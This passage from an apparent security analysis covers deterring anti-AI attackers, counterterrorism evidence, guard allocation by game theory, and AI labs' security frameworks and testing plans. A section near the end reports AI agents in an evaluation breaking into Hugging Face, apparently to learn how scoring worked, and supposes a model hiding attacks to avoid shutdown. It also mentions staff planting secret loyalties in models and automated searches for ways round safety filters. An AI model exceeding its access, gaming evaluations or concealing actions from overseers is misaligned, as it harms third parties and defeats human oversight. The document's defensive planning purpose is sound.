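A large attack needs people to pay for it, supply it and shelter those who carry it out. Some of these people care less about the cause than the attacker does. The threat of prison may not deter an arsonist but may still deter the friend who was going to lend him a van. Deterring helpers helps against an anarchist network that attacks power lines year after year. It helps less against a man who travels alone to an executive's house, because he may have no helpers.

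A would-be attacker is also easier to deter early, when he can't know whether his plan will work. Suppose he values a successful attack at 100. While he is still choosing a target, he thinks he has a 5 percent chance of success, so an expected loss of more than 5 would make him give up. On the night of the attack, he puts his chance at 80 percent, and it would take an expected loss of more than 80 to stop him. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that states should threaten to act at an early stage, even though early preparations are often the hardest to detect. But early preparations also look a lot like ordinary life, so acting on them will catch more innocent people.

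Trager and Zagorcheva's most original argument is that states can deter a group by putting its political goals at risk. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines, cared more about its local aims than about helping al-Qaida. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of those aims, and could withdraw these concessions if the group worked with al-Qaida. In 1996 Hezbollah agreed to stop attacking targets inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese allies agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that this agreement had generally held, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006, a few months after their article appeared.

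Putting an anti-AI attacker's goals at risk is harder. A government could warn opponents of data centres that they will lose their planning hearings if anyone turns to violence, but that would punish thousands of peaceful people for a stranger's act. The movement itself is better placed to impose a penalty. When PauseAI condemned the San Francisco attack, it told anyone hoping to become a hero of the movement that he would be rejected instead.

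Some attackers' aims make a bargain impossible. An anarchist who wants industrial civilisation to collapse has no lawful way to achieve it, unlike a resident who wants a data centre moved. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that a state cannot deter a highly motivated group whose preferences are the exact opposite of its own, and they warn that if such a group goes quiet, it may only be preparing something larger.

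### Stopping the act and limiting its effect

Trager and Zagorcheva expect only one approach, hardening targets, to help against every kind of group. But when an attacker wants to send a message, preventing the attack and limiting its effect are separate tasks, because an attack that does little damage can still get wide attention, as the firebomb at Sam Altman's house did when it made international news.

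The hypothetical expressive attacker from the previous section valued an attack at 10.8. Backup equipment that reduced the value of success from 10 to 2 would lower that only to 8.4. If instead his satisfaction from the act fell from 8 to 4, and the value he puts on a public punishment fell from 7 to 2, the attack would be worth 2.3 to him, and he would choose lawful protest if he valued it at 3. Defenders can't set these values directly, but the attacker's audience and alternatives deserve as much thought as physical defenses. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) lists making nonviolent action easier among a government's basic options, along with making attacks harder and destroying a group's assets.

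### Metal detectors and where the hijackers went

The classic evidence on displacement comes from airports. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled how the number of attacks of each type depended on the recent numbers of every type, then tested whether six policies had changed the pattern.

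Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which produced two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler later concluded that attackers' shift from protected buildings to people may have reduced the number of incidents but increased the human toll.

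Trager and Zagorcheva see displacement as partly a success. Al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because those in the Middle East were better protected, and Trager and Zagorcheva think the group would have done more damage if valuable targets had been easier to hit. They may be right, but the two bombings killed more than 200 people.

A developer that fortifies its data centre should therefore expect some attackers to consider the substation, the contractors or the homes of its staff instead. The worst outcome would be a shift from attacking buildings to attacking people. It is uncertain how many attackers would switch targets. The groups in the airport data had the skills for several kinds of attack, and a hijacker who wanted hostages could take them elsewhere. But a man angry about a data centre being built near his home may have no other target in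 mind.

Public Safety Canada summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. The review also found that some measures may have made matters worse.

### Repression and concession

When threats don't work, governments often try harsher ones. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) used a hazard model to estimate how each of six British measures taken between 1969 and 1992 changed the risk of a new attack.

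The risk rose after three of the six measures, an effect known as backlash. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance lists these as the internment of nearly 2,000 suspects, a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals while making the local police responsible for security, and the killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar. Two other measures had no apparent effect. The risk fell only after Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops.

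Each measure happened once, during a changing conflict, so the model can't fully separate its effect from those of other events. The results still count against assuming that a tougher response is safer. Soldiers in Gibraltar shot three particular people and backlash still followed, so it doesn't come only from measures that target a whole community. The measure that succeeded is harder to copy, since nobody is going to station an army around the AI industry. Anti-technology cells also have far less local support than the IRA had, so a heavy-handed response may bring them fewer recruits.

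In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) asked whether a government can reduce terrorism by making it more worthwhile to abstain. They used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for Israeli government actions, and assistants corrected the roughly 30 percent of its output that was wrong. They graded the actions on a seven-point scale from full concession to deadly force. They then compared the actions directed at Palestinians with 1,208 Palestinian attacks over 191 months between 1987 and 2004, controlling for the number of attacks in the previous four months.

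More repression was not followed by fewer attacks the next month in any period, and during the Second Intifada, the uprising that began in 2000, it was followed by more. Dugan and Chenoweth's results did not support their expectation that repression that hit uninvolved people would provoke the most violence.

The results for concessions are more encouraging but less simple. Over the whole period, attacks rose as Israel's conciliatory actions increased to about eight a month, then fell as the number grew further, though the initial rise could easily be due to chance. On the study's rounded coefficients, a month with eight such actions led to about 21 percent more attacks than a month with none, and it took about 16 actions to bring attacks back down to the level of a month with none. Israel averaged fewer than eight a month. During the Second Intifada, attacks fell steadily as conciliatory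 actions increased.

Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, repeated part of the analysis for 1987 to 1992, using mainly declassified security records, and found no evidence that concessions had the effect originally reported. They argue that states conceal repression and publicise concessions, so counts based on news reports understate repression relative to concessions. Their data end well before the Second Intifada, when the original finding was clearest, but that finding also relies on news reports.

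The Israeli study concerns a dispute over territory and military occupation, which is very different from a dispute over AI, and a company cannot offer concessions such as lifting a curfew. At most, the study gives a developer reason to consider an attacker's lawful alternatives as well as his penalties, though one or two conciliatory gestures might not achieve anything.

### Mental illness and lone attackers

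In *A False Dichotomy* (2014), Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone attackers with a matched sample of people from terrorist groups. Nearly 32 percent of the lone attackers had a diagnosed mental illness, against 3.4 percent of the group members, according to Medical Xpress (2014). Corner and Gill suggest that recruiters may turn away people who seem erratic.

The odds of mental illness were 13.49 times as high among lone attackers as among members of groups. The Combating Terrorism Center, at the US Military Academy, reports this as "13.5 times more likely", but odds are not the same as likelihood, and the rate among lone attackers was only about nine times the rate among group members. The difference may also be partly due to record-keeping, because journalists and defence lawyers have more reason to investigate the mental health of someone who acted alone than that of one member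 of a cell.

A systematic review by Sarma and colleagues, *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, found no general link between mental health difficulties and terrorism, though it too found higher rates among lone attackers. An earlier review, which it cites, found an average rate of confirmed diagnoses of 14.4 percent across 19 studies. The rate was 17 percent in studies with access to closed records and about 10 percent in those using public sources, so public sources probably miss many diagnoses.

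A diagnosis is still not a useful warning sign, because two-thirds of the lone attackers had none and almost everyone who has one will never attack anybody. Corner and Gill also found that the lone attackers with a mental illness were more likely than the others to be facing a change in their lives, to have recently experienced prejudice and to be under stress. They were also about 18 times more likely to have a spouse or partner involved in a wider movement, though that figure is rough because only about 38 of the 119 attackers had an illness. Somebody close to such a person may notice that he is getting worse, and may be more willing to call for help if the call can lead to a doctor as well as the police.

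The sample covered attackers acting for many different causes, but too few people have attacked AI targets to know whether the pattern holds for people who do.

### Assessing threats by preparation

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for evidence of a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action.

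Imagine that one man posts every day that AI executives belong in prison. Another has never mentioned AI online, but a guard has seen him photographing the gates of the same substation on three evenings, and a contractor says he asked when the shifts change. An assessor who searched for hostile opinions would find only the first man. Under the Counter Extremism Project's criteria, the second man is the higher priority because he has a target and has done reconnaissance. He may still be a photographer or a man looking for work, so the next step is to find out more, perhaps just by asking him.

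The Counter Extremism Project points out that local police, utilities, planning authorities and private contractors may each hold only part of the relevant information. In practice, they and the site's guards may never share what they know. An operator can address this at little expense by naming one person to whom all of them report odd incidents, and by agreeing with the local police beforehand what that person will pass on. The operator also needs a rule for deleting reports that lead nowhere, or the file will gradually fill with the names of people who were never found to pose a threat.

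The same standard should apply to staff. An engineer who quietly obtains access to training systems that his job doesn't require has given some sign of planning sabotage, whatever he thinks of the company's next model, but telling a meeting that the model is reckless is no such sign.

### Exposed people and backup systems

The San Francisco suspect allegedly had a list of names and home addresses that included board members and investors as well as executives, according to Veilleux-Lepage's article in CTC Sentinel (2026). A developer that guards only its chief executive would leave most people on such a list unprotected. Researchers are also at risk; Lubrano recalls that an eco-extremist network killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011. Cheap measures, such as removing home addresses from public databases and giving staff a contact for reporting suspicious parcels, can protect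 far more people than bodyguards.

Local officials have less protection than company staff. The councillor who approves a data centre usually lives near it and has no security department, and the Counter Extremism Project expects attackers to look for easier targets as executives and company sites become better protected. The developer has the money to help but shouldn't give it to the councillor, because a gift to somebody who votes on its planning application would look like a bribe. The developer could instead pay into a city-controlled security fund that covers every official, including those who vote against the project.

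Redundancy, or having spare systems ready to take over, helps whatever the attacker's motive and without anyone having to identify him first. But a data centre's own backups don't protect the surrounding area. In 2022 anarchists in Grenoble meant to hit two technology companies, but cut off power to thousands of people and hundreds of businesses, Lubrano reports. In 2025 an arson attack on pylons near a technology park in Berlin left tens of thousands of households without electricity for days. Generators would have kept a data centre running through either attack, which would have thwarted an attacker trying to disrupt AI but not one who wanted a spectacle. A second supply route for the whole district would do more against both kinds of attacker, though it costs more and the operator can't build it alone.

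### Giving attackers less of an audience

Some attackers act to inspire imitators, a tactic known as "propaganda of the deed". Limiting publicity should make an attack less rewarding to them. A company can describe what happened and who was hurt without repeating the attacker's slogans or publishing his photograph. It can also avoid saying that he has shaken the industry, which may be what he wants to hear.

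There are good reasons not to hide an attack entirely. Courts hold trials in public, staff need to know about dangers to themselves, and secrecy would keep other operators from learning from the attack. Publicity can also help police catch an attacker. American newspapers gave Theodore Kaczynski an audience when they published his manifesto in 1995, but his brother recognised the ideas and the style, and police arrested Kaczynski the following April. He might have stayed free if the newspapers had not published it.

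Attackers can also find an audience without the press. In April 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome for allegedly preparing attacks inspired by Kaczynski. According to Lubrano, the man ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. Restraint by companies and newspapers is worth trying because it has little downside, but it would probably have little effect on someone who already has his own audience.

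### Somewhere to take an objection

Most opponents of a data centre have practical complaints about electricity prices, water, noise or land. The Counter Extremism Project recommends that developers disclose how much energy and water a site will use, that authorities consult residents before approving it, and that residents have a usable right of appeal. It also wants companies to name a person responsible when an AI system harms someone. That would narrow what Veilleux-Lepage calls the accountability gap, but it might also make that person a target, so an office with an address and a duty to reply may be safer.

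An objection process is a real alternative to violence only if it can change the result. If residents attend six hearings and then discover that the company signed the construction contract before the first one, they will reasonably feel cheated. A developer that can't move the site may still be able to change the cooling system, limit noise at night or pay for the grid upgrade. It should say at the start which of these are open to negotiation.

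Trager and Zagorcheva warn that accommodating one group may encourage others to demand the same treatment. A council that ignored residents for a year and gave way a week after a shooting would teach other groups that violence works. If it cancelled the hearings in response to the shooting, it would punish the people who had used them. The safest course is to offer the same process before and after an attack, with the same chance of success.

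Employees need a separate channel for raising concerns because many of those concerns are confidential. A researcher who believes his employer is building something catastrophic may be unable to describe the problem to outsiders without breaking the law or his contract. A useful channel would lead to someone who can delay a project and whose pay doesn't depend on its launch. It would give the researcher a written answer by a fixed date, and a lawful route to a regulator if that answer is unconvincing.

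Giving researchers a fair hearing would raise the value of staying within the rules, much as concessions do in Dugan and Chenoweth's account. A researcher who loses may still be angry, but he would have had to explain his fears to colleagues who could check them. If he was right, the company would have learned about a real problem, which is more valuable than identifying a potential saboteur.

### The dispute over "anti-tech extremism"

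In late May 2026, news outlets reported that American law enforcement agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, had warned of large protests and violent extremism aimed at AI and data centres. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) collects the coverage, with machine-written summaries. Wired used the phrase "anti-tech extremism" in its headline, and Gizmodo used "anti-tech violent extremism" in its own. Android Authority warned that anti-AI activism might put people on a watchlist, and Gadget Review said in its headline that the FBI now saw criticism of AI as domestic terrorism.

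There are good reasons to have such a category. The Counter Extremism Project notes that many counter-terrorism systems look for known organisations, money trails or a clear ideology, and an attack on a data centre may involve none of these. If police in one city file a shooting under local politics and police in another file an arson under anarchism, nobody will see a connection. Lubrano, who is critical of heavy-handed policing, also wants researchers to recode attacks in existing databases that had an anti-technology motive.

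A threat category for anti-AI extremism may end up covering people instead of attacks. A warning that groups big protests with violent extremism encourages officers to watch the protesters, most of whom are doing nothing wrong. The Counter Extremism Project thinks this would also make it harder to find the few who are preparing violence. Veilleux-Lepage argues that treating opposition to AI as a security threat would probably speed up the violence by convincing people that peaceful objection is pointless. That prediction follows from his theory and nobody has tested it on AI, though the backlash after internment in Northern Ireland gives it some support.

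Lubrano objects to the politics of a new American counter-terrorism strategy, which makes far-left terrorism one of its top priorities and describes Europe as an incubator of terrorism. He cites Europol figures in which left-wing and anarchist attacks, including failed and foiled ones, made up 46 percent of the European total in 2023, 26 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. Most of these attacks damaged property, and few hurt anyone. Far-right eco-fascists have also attacked technology, and some recent suspects had no ties to any movement, so an agency that looked for anti-technology violence only on the left would miss part of it.

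Much of the disagreement would disappear if agencies used the label only for crimes and concrete preparations to commit them. Analysts could then count attacks and compare methods without opening files on people who go to meetings. Before recording anyone, an officer could ask whether the same conduct would justify a record if the person had no opinion about AI. Photographing a substation's locks on three evenings probably would justify one, but carrying a placard outside it would not.

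### When the attacker is an AI agent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

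An AI agent has no career to lose and cannot be sent to prison. A developer can put a warning in its instructions, which may change what it does, but the agent may fail to follow the warning, as with any other instruction. Shutting the model down after an attack prevents a repeat but does not deter the first attack. If training somehow gave a model a tendency to avoid shutdown, the threat of shutdown might lead it to hide its attacks instead of giving them up.

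Having many attackers makes the problem worse. If each of 700 agents had one chance in a thousand of getting past a defence, and their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about half the time. Agents that share what they learn could do better. The victim's defences therefore have to withstand many attempts that each take little effort, by attackers that don't tire and aren't deterred by threats.

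Deterrence has to act on the developer, which has money, a reputation and control over the test. Suppose stronger isolation would cost a developer $2 million and cut the chance of a break-out from 5 percent to 1 percent. If a break-out does $100 million of damage to other people, the isolation prevents $4 million of expected damage, twice its cost. But a developer that expects to pay only $10 million after a break-out would reduce its expected payments by just $400,000, so it has a financial reason to take the risk. Making it liable for the full damage would give it a financial reason to buy the isolation.

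A developer's liability for an attack by its agents shouldn't depend on whether anyone at the company intended it. Otherwise the developer could escape by blaming the model, and so could an employee who had deliberately pointed the agents at a rival. Heavy penalties give a developer a reason to keep quiet when it discovers what its agents have done, and the victim may not find out unless the developer discloses it. Regulators should therefore punish concealment much more severely than a break-out that the developer promptly reports.

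## Dividing the defence among attackers and checking it

A developer may know which attackers it can deter and which it has to stop, but it still has only one budget for all of them. Guards sent to one site leave another exposed, and an attacker who is watching will notice. Game theorists have worked on this problem with police forces, and some of their results apply to AI developers.

### Committing first

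In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other sees that move before choosing its own. In the security version, a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a way of dividing them among the targets. The attacker watches for a while and then chooses the target that offers him the most.

If a defender always guards the same gate, the attacker will go to another one. It is better to fix the probability of guarding each gate and use those probabilities to choose each day's post at random. An attacker who watches can then learn how often guards stand at each gate, but not where they will be tomorrow.

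Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to randomise where they put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and where they send dog patrols in the terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* describes the method as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the police don't know which type of attacker they face, so they give each type a probability and estimate what each target is worth to it. Officers can override the schedule when local conditions require it. It is hard to show that ARMOR has prevented an attack, because attacks on any one airport are rare and the police can't leave some terminals unguarded for comparison.

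### Two sites and one unit of protection

Suppose a developer has two sites. Both the developer and the attacker value site A at 10 and site B at 4. The developer can guard only one site at a time, and an attack on a guarded site always fails.

If the guards spend a share *a* of their time at A, an attacker expects to gain 10(1 − a) from attacking A and 4a from attacking B. He will choose whichever is larger, so the developer does best by making the two gains equal. This happens when a = 10/14, so the guards spend 0.714 of their time at A and 0.286 at B. The developer's expected loss is then 2.86, whichever the attacker chooses.

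The last column of this table shows the expected loss from an ideological attacker who hates what happens at B and attacks B 80 percent of the time, regardless of how the guards are placed.

| Share of time at A | Loss if he attacks A | Loss if he attacks B | Loss to a strategic attacker | Loss to the ideological attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 0.714 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
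| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the developer faces only the ideological attacker, it should guard only B, which cuts the loss to 2.0. But a strategic attacker would see that A was unguarded and attack it, causing a loss of 10. If the chance that the attacker is strategic is above about 11 percent, the developer should go back to the equalising split.

The case for guarding only B also depends heavily on the 80 percent figure. If the ideological attacker actually chooses B 70 percent of the time, the loss is 3.0, which is worse than under the equalising split.

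The two sides may value the sites differently. Suppose a strategic attacker values B at 8 because it is famous, while the developer still values it at 4. If the guards spend 56 percent of their time at A, the attacker slightly prefers B, and the developer expects to lose only 2.24. Knowing what the attacker wants lets the developer steer him towards the site whose loss would hurt it less. This would be a poor idea if there were many people at B.

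Real defences are more complicated than those in the example. A developer can randomise patrols, log searches and spot checks on training data, but it can't move a wall between sites every day, and guards sometimes fail. The example is most useful for showing how much worse a plan would do against an attacker other than the one it was designed for.

### Planning for the worst or for the likely

Planning for the worst case makes sense when an attacker can watch, wait and change targets, as an intelligence service can, or when nobody can undo the loss, as with copied weights. Estimated odds of attack are more useful against attackers who are numerous and adapt little. For example, a developer that sees thousands of login attempts with stolen passwords each month can measure which systems these attackers try.

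Ideological attackers are harder to plan for. A fixation may make their target predictable, but there are few cases to learn from. If four of five known attackers had chosen sites like B, the best estimate of how often such attackers choose them would be 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. The rate must be above 71 percent for guarding only B to make sense.

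A compromise is to set the largest tolerable loss and use the estimated odds only within that limit. A developer that could survive a loss of 5 but not 10 might guard each site half the time. Its expected loss from the ideological attacker would be 2.6, slightly less than under the equalising split, and a strategic attacker could cause an expected loss of no more than 5.

### A sample threat table

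A hypothetical developer has 900 employees and one of the leading closed models. It trains the model at its own site in a country at peace and serves some customers from a rented data centre in the Gulf. At the end of 2026, its threat table might look like this.

| Attacker | Aim | Capability | What deters him | What remains if deterrence fails | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
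| Rival firm | Copy the model's abilities | Money and many accounts, with little need to hack | Poor returns from distillation | Closing accounts, sharing evidence with other developers | A free model catches up |
| Departing engineer | Take insights to a new job | An insider's access | A high chance of being traced | Limits on what any one person knows | A team learns that its project will close |
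| Foreign intelligence service | Use the weights in secret | OC4, or OC5 if the model is a top priority | A low chance of success | Limits on outgoing data, early discovery | The model gains a military use that no free model has |
| State at war near the Gulf site | Hurt an economy or an army | Drones and missiles | Other governments, if anyone | Data copied to another region | A public threat against such sites |
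| Criminal group | Ransom or resale | OC3, more dangerous with a bribed employee | Likely failure and the lack of a buyer | Offline backups | AI tools that make a syndicate's skills cheap |
| Subverter on the staff, including a leader | A model that secretly serves him | Access, and perhaps power over the checks | Recorded changes that need a colleague's approval | Outside audits, inspection of agents' commands | Somebody gains the power to waive a review |
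| Anti-technology attacker | Damage or attention | Little hacking skill, but able to start a fire | Likely arrest, unless he wants a trial | A second power supply, protection for staff at home | Reports of someone studying the substation |
| The developer's own AI agents | Complete a task by forbidden means | Rises with each new model | Nothing reliable, though liability may deter the developer | Isolation and monitoring | A new model is better at hacking |

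The full version should also give an owner, a date and the evidence for each row.

A table like this also helps the developer set its budget, because some measures help against several attackers. A rule that two people must approve sensitive changes hinders the departing engineer, the bribed employee and the subverter. The developer should probably pay for such measures before it buys anything that works against only one attacker, unless that attacker could cause a catastrophe.

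The subverter is difficult to grade because RAND's scale was made for theft. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and secret loyalties, proposes three levels of protection for a model's integrity, based on RAND's scale. The second level is meant to withstand OC4 attackers and the third OC5. The paper recommends that NIST develop these levels as voluntary standards for leading developers.

### What the laboratories say they can stop

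RAND thinks companies are right to keep parts of their threat models secret. But it also points out that one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threats can affect people far outside the company, so outsiders need some way to know what the security measures are supposed to achieve.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) set out a security standard called ASL-3 for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covered attacks by activists who hack, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. A revision that month excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

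Anthropic made this exclusion because it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that the few employees capable of stealing the weights made little difference to the risk. This argument is reasonable for weapons made by amateurs, but much weaker for a foreign government that wants the weights for itself, since recruiting an insider is one of the best ways to get them.

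Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but no longer defines future protections by a fixed list of controls. The goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company adds that it can't assure a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

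Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4, which is meant to stop the routine operations of leading states. It also recommends insider controls that would apply to everyone up to the chief executive, including the leader in the sample table. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone, so customers can't assume they describe its present defences.

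OpenAI lists security measures in its *Frontier Governance Framework* but doesn't say which attackers it expects them to defeat, such as criminal groups or intelligence services. The measures include encrypted weights, approval by several people, staff screening, outside testing and limits on what can leave the systems that run its models. The newsletter AI Lab Watch made a similar complaint about another OpenAI policy in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and asked for a discussion of which attackers OpenAI does and doesn't plan to withstand.

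OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, and during development for those with "Critical" ones. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident had made work on monitoring and containment more urgent. Its threat model had therefore come to include its own agents, whatever it decides to publish about human attackers.

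Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. SL2 is not designed to stop organised criminals, insiders or states.

The largest gap in these documents, compared with the sample table, is defence against a foreign intelligence service. None of the three companies promises in them to stop an OC5 operation. The documents also focus on theft and misuse, so they contain little about how a company would cope with arson or a missile.

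### Work towards SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for stopping OC5 attackers. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published it as a preliminary draft in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Thiergart (2025) had earlier discussed making this possible within three years, in *Security*. The draft therefore begins with whatever takes longest, such as buildings and special hardware. A developer can't easily add radio shielding to a finished data centre or redesign a chip it has already bought.

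Like RAND's SL5, the draft relies on an isolated network and limits on how fast data can leave. The weights would sit in smaller enclaves inside that network, each in a single building, and any transfer too large to send at the permitted rate would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. This could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, even though spreading out is also a defence against missiles.

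Thiergart and colleagues would apply different parts of a US government standard for secure rooms depending on whether the developer is worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, stolen insights and AI systems acting on their own. A developer that leaves saboteurs out of its threat model could therefore build to the wrong parts of the standard.

The draft doesn't settle whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or how to detect poisoned data from a capable attacker, which nobody can yet do reliably. It also has no measures specific to misaligned AI, although its authors treat misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat and expect many of the other defences to help.

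Anthropic's experience suggests that isolating networks is difficult but may be feasible. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that by October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its work, and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not focus on the corresponding physical controls, so they are better evidence of how much network isolation would slow work than of how much SL5 would.

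Standards for everyone else are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, came out for public comment in July 2026. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes it as an analysis of threats and security gaps, with basic recommendations. A NIST workshop the same month included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). SL3 is probably more useful for most developers, at least until they have something that a leading state would spend years trying to steal.

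### Testing the plan

A threat table is a set of guesses, and a developer can test many of them without waiting for an attack.

**Outside red teams** are attackers hired to try to break in. They should have a goal, such as copying a decoy file as large as the weights, and be free to choose their own route. The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists plans from 2024 for outside teams to simulate attacks by insiders and attacks through software suppliers. The company also planned physical tests and traps containing fake weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a trap, so an alarm from one deserves immediate attention.

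Testers need access to the parts of the system that the company rarely thinks about. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testers who attacked only the public product would have found the filters working.

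Outsiders can also find a case missing from the table. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and pointed out that the company's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended improvements.

Automation may make it practical to repeat some tests for every new model. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways around its biological weapons filters and compared it with people the company pays to find them. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, and it concerned misuse of a model, so it doesn't show that machines can replace people who test locks or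 check whether guards take bribes.

**Insider exercises** start with the access a real employee has. A volunteer from the research staff might spend a week trying to take the decoy file, with only a few managers informed. The developer learns whether anyone notices and how quickly. The developer should not tempt unsuspecting employees with fake bribes, because that would teach them to distrust the people they are supposed to tell about real bribes.

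**Recovery drills** test the entries in the column for what remains if deterrence fails. In a drill, the team might have to restart a training run from a saved copy at another site while the original site and its nearest backup are both unavailable. Rehearsing the loss of a single site may not be enough, as Yandex found.

Staff also have to practise deciding when to shut systems down. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates this decision. Suppose an alarm has a 5 percent chance of being a real theft that would cost $100 million, and stopping it means closing a cluster for three days at $1 million a day. The shutdown costs $3 million and prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so it is worth doing. A night-shift engineer who has never practised this decision is unlikely to work this out during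 an alarm and then stop the company's most important project on their own authority.

**Forecasts** show whether the people who write the table are good at it. They should give probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether the red team will reach the decoy this quarter. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. If a security chief gives each of 20 events a 10 percent chance and five of them happen, he scores 0.21. Had he said 25 percent each time, he would have scored about 0.19. If events he considers unlikely keep happening, he is underestimating the risk, though one such event proves little.

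Anthropic publishes its security goals with dates and phrases such as "moderate confidence", and later reports how they turned out. This is better than what most companies do, but numerical confidence levels would be easier to score, and it would also help to have an outside judge. Anthropic itself judged that it had "broadly achieved" its isolated network goal, although the original goal included physical controls that it later set aside.

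**Review dates** prevent outdated entries from staying in the table by default. Anthropic publishes a report on its risks every three to six months and commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. OpenAI assesses its governance framework at least every 12 months. A year is too long between reviews of the capability column. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, and that methods the company had linked to a suspected state group in November 2025 have since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The events in the table's last column should prompt an immediate review, regardless of the scheduled date.

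### Signs of a bad plan

A plan that spends everything on one attacker usually reflects the last incident or the interests of whoever wrote it. A developer that has just been hacked may isolate its weights at great expense and leave the substation protected only by a wire fence. The two-site example gives a quick way to check for this imbalance. Somebody who knows the plan should play each attacker in turn, choose the best target and work out the loss. If one loss is several times larger than the others, the developer should move some of the money towards stopping that attacker.

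Often nobody is responsible for physical risk as a whole because the responsibility is split among so many people. A utility runs the substation, a landlord employs the guards, and nobody is assigned to protect a researcher's home. Guidance is also still being developed. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026), published in July, are meant as a foundation for more detailed best practices that the association has yet to write. The person who collects reports of odd incidents could also take responsibility for physical risk, if given a budget and the authority to call the utility, the landlord and the police.

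The last sign is a table whose entries have never changed. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The new rating is debatable, but Anthropic did publicly revise its estimate in response to events. A developer whose table did not change after the drone strikes in the Gulf and the attack on Hugging Face should find out when someone last reviewed it.
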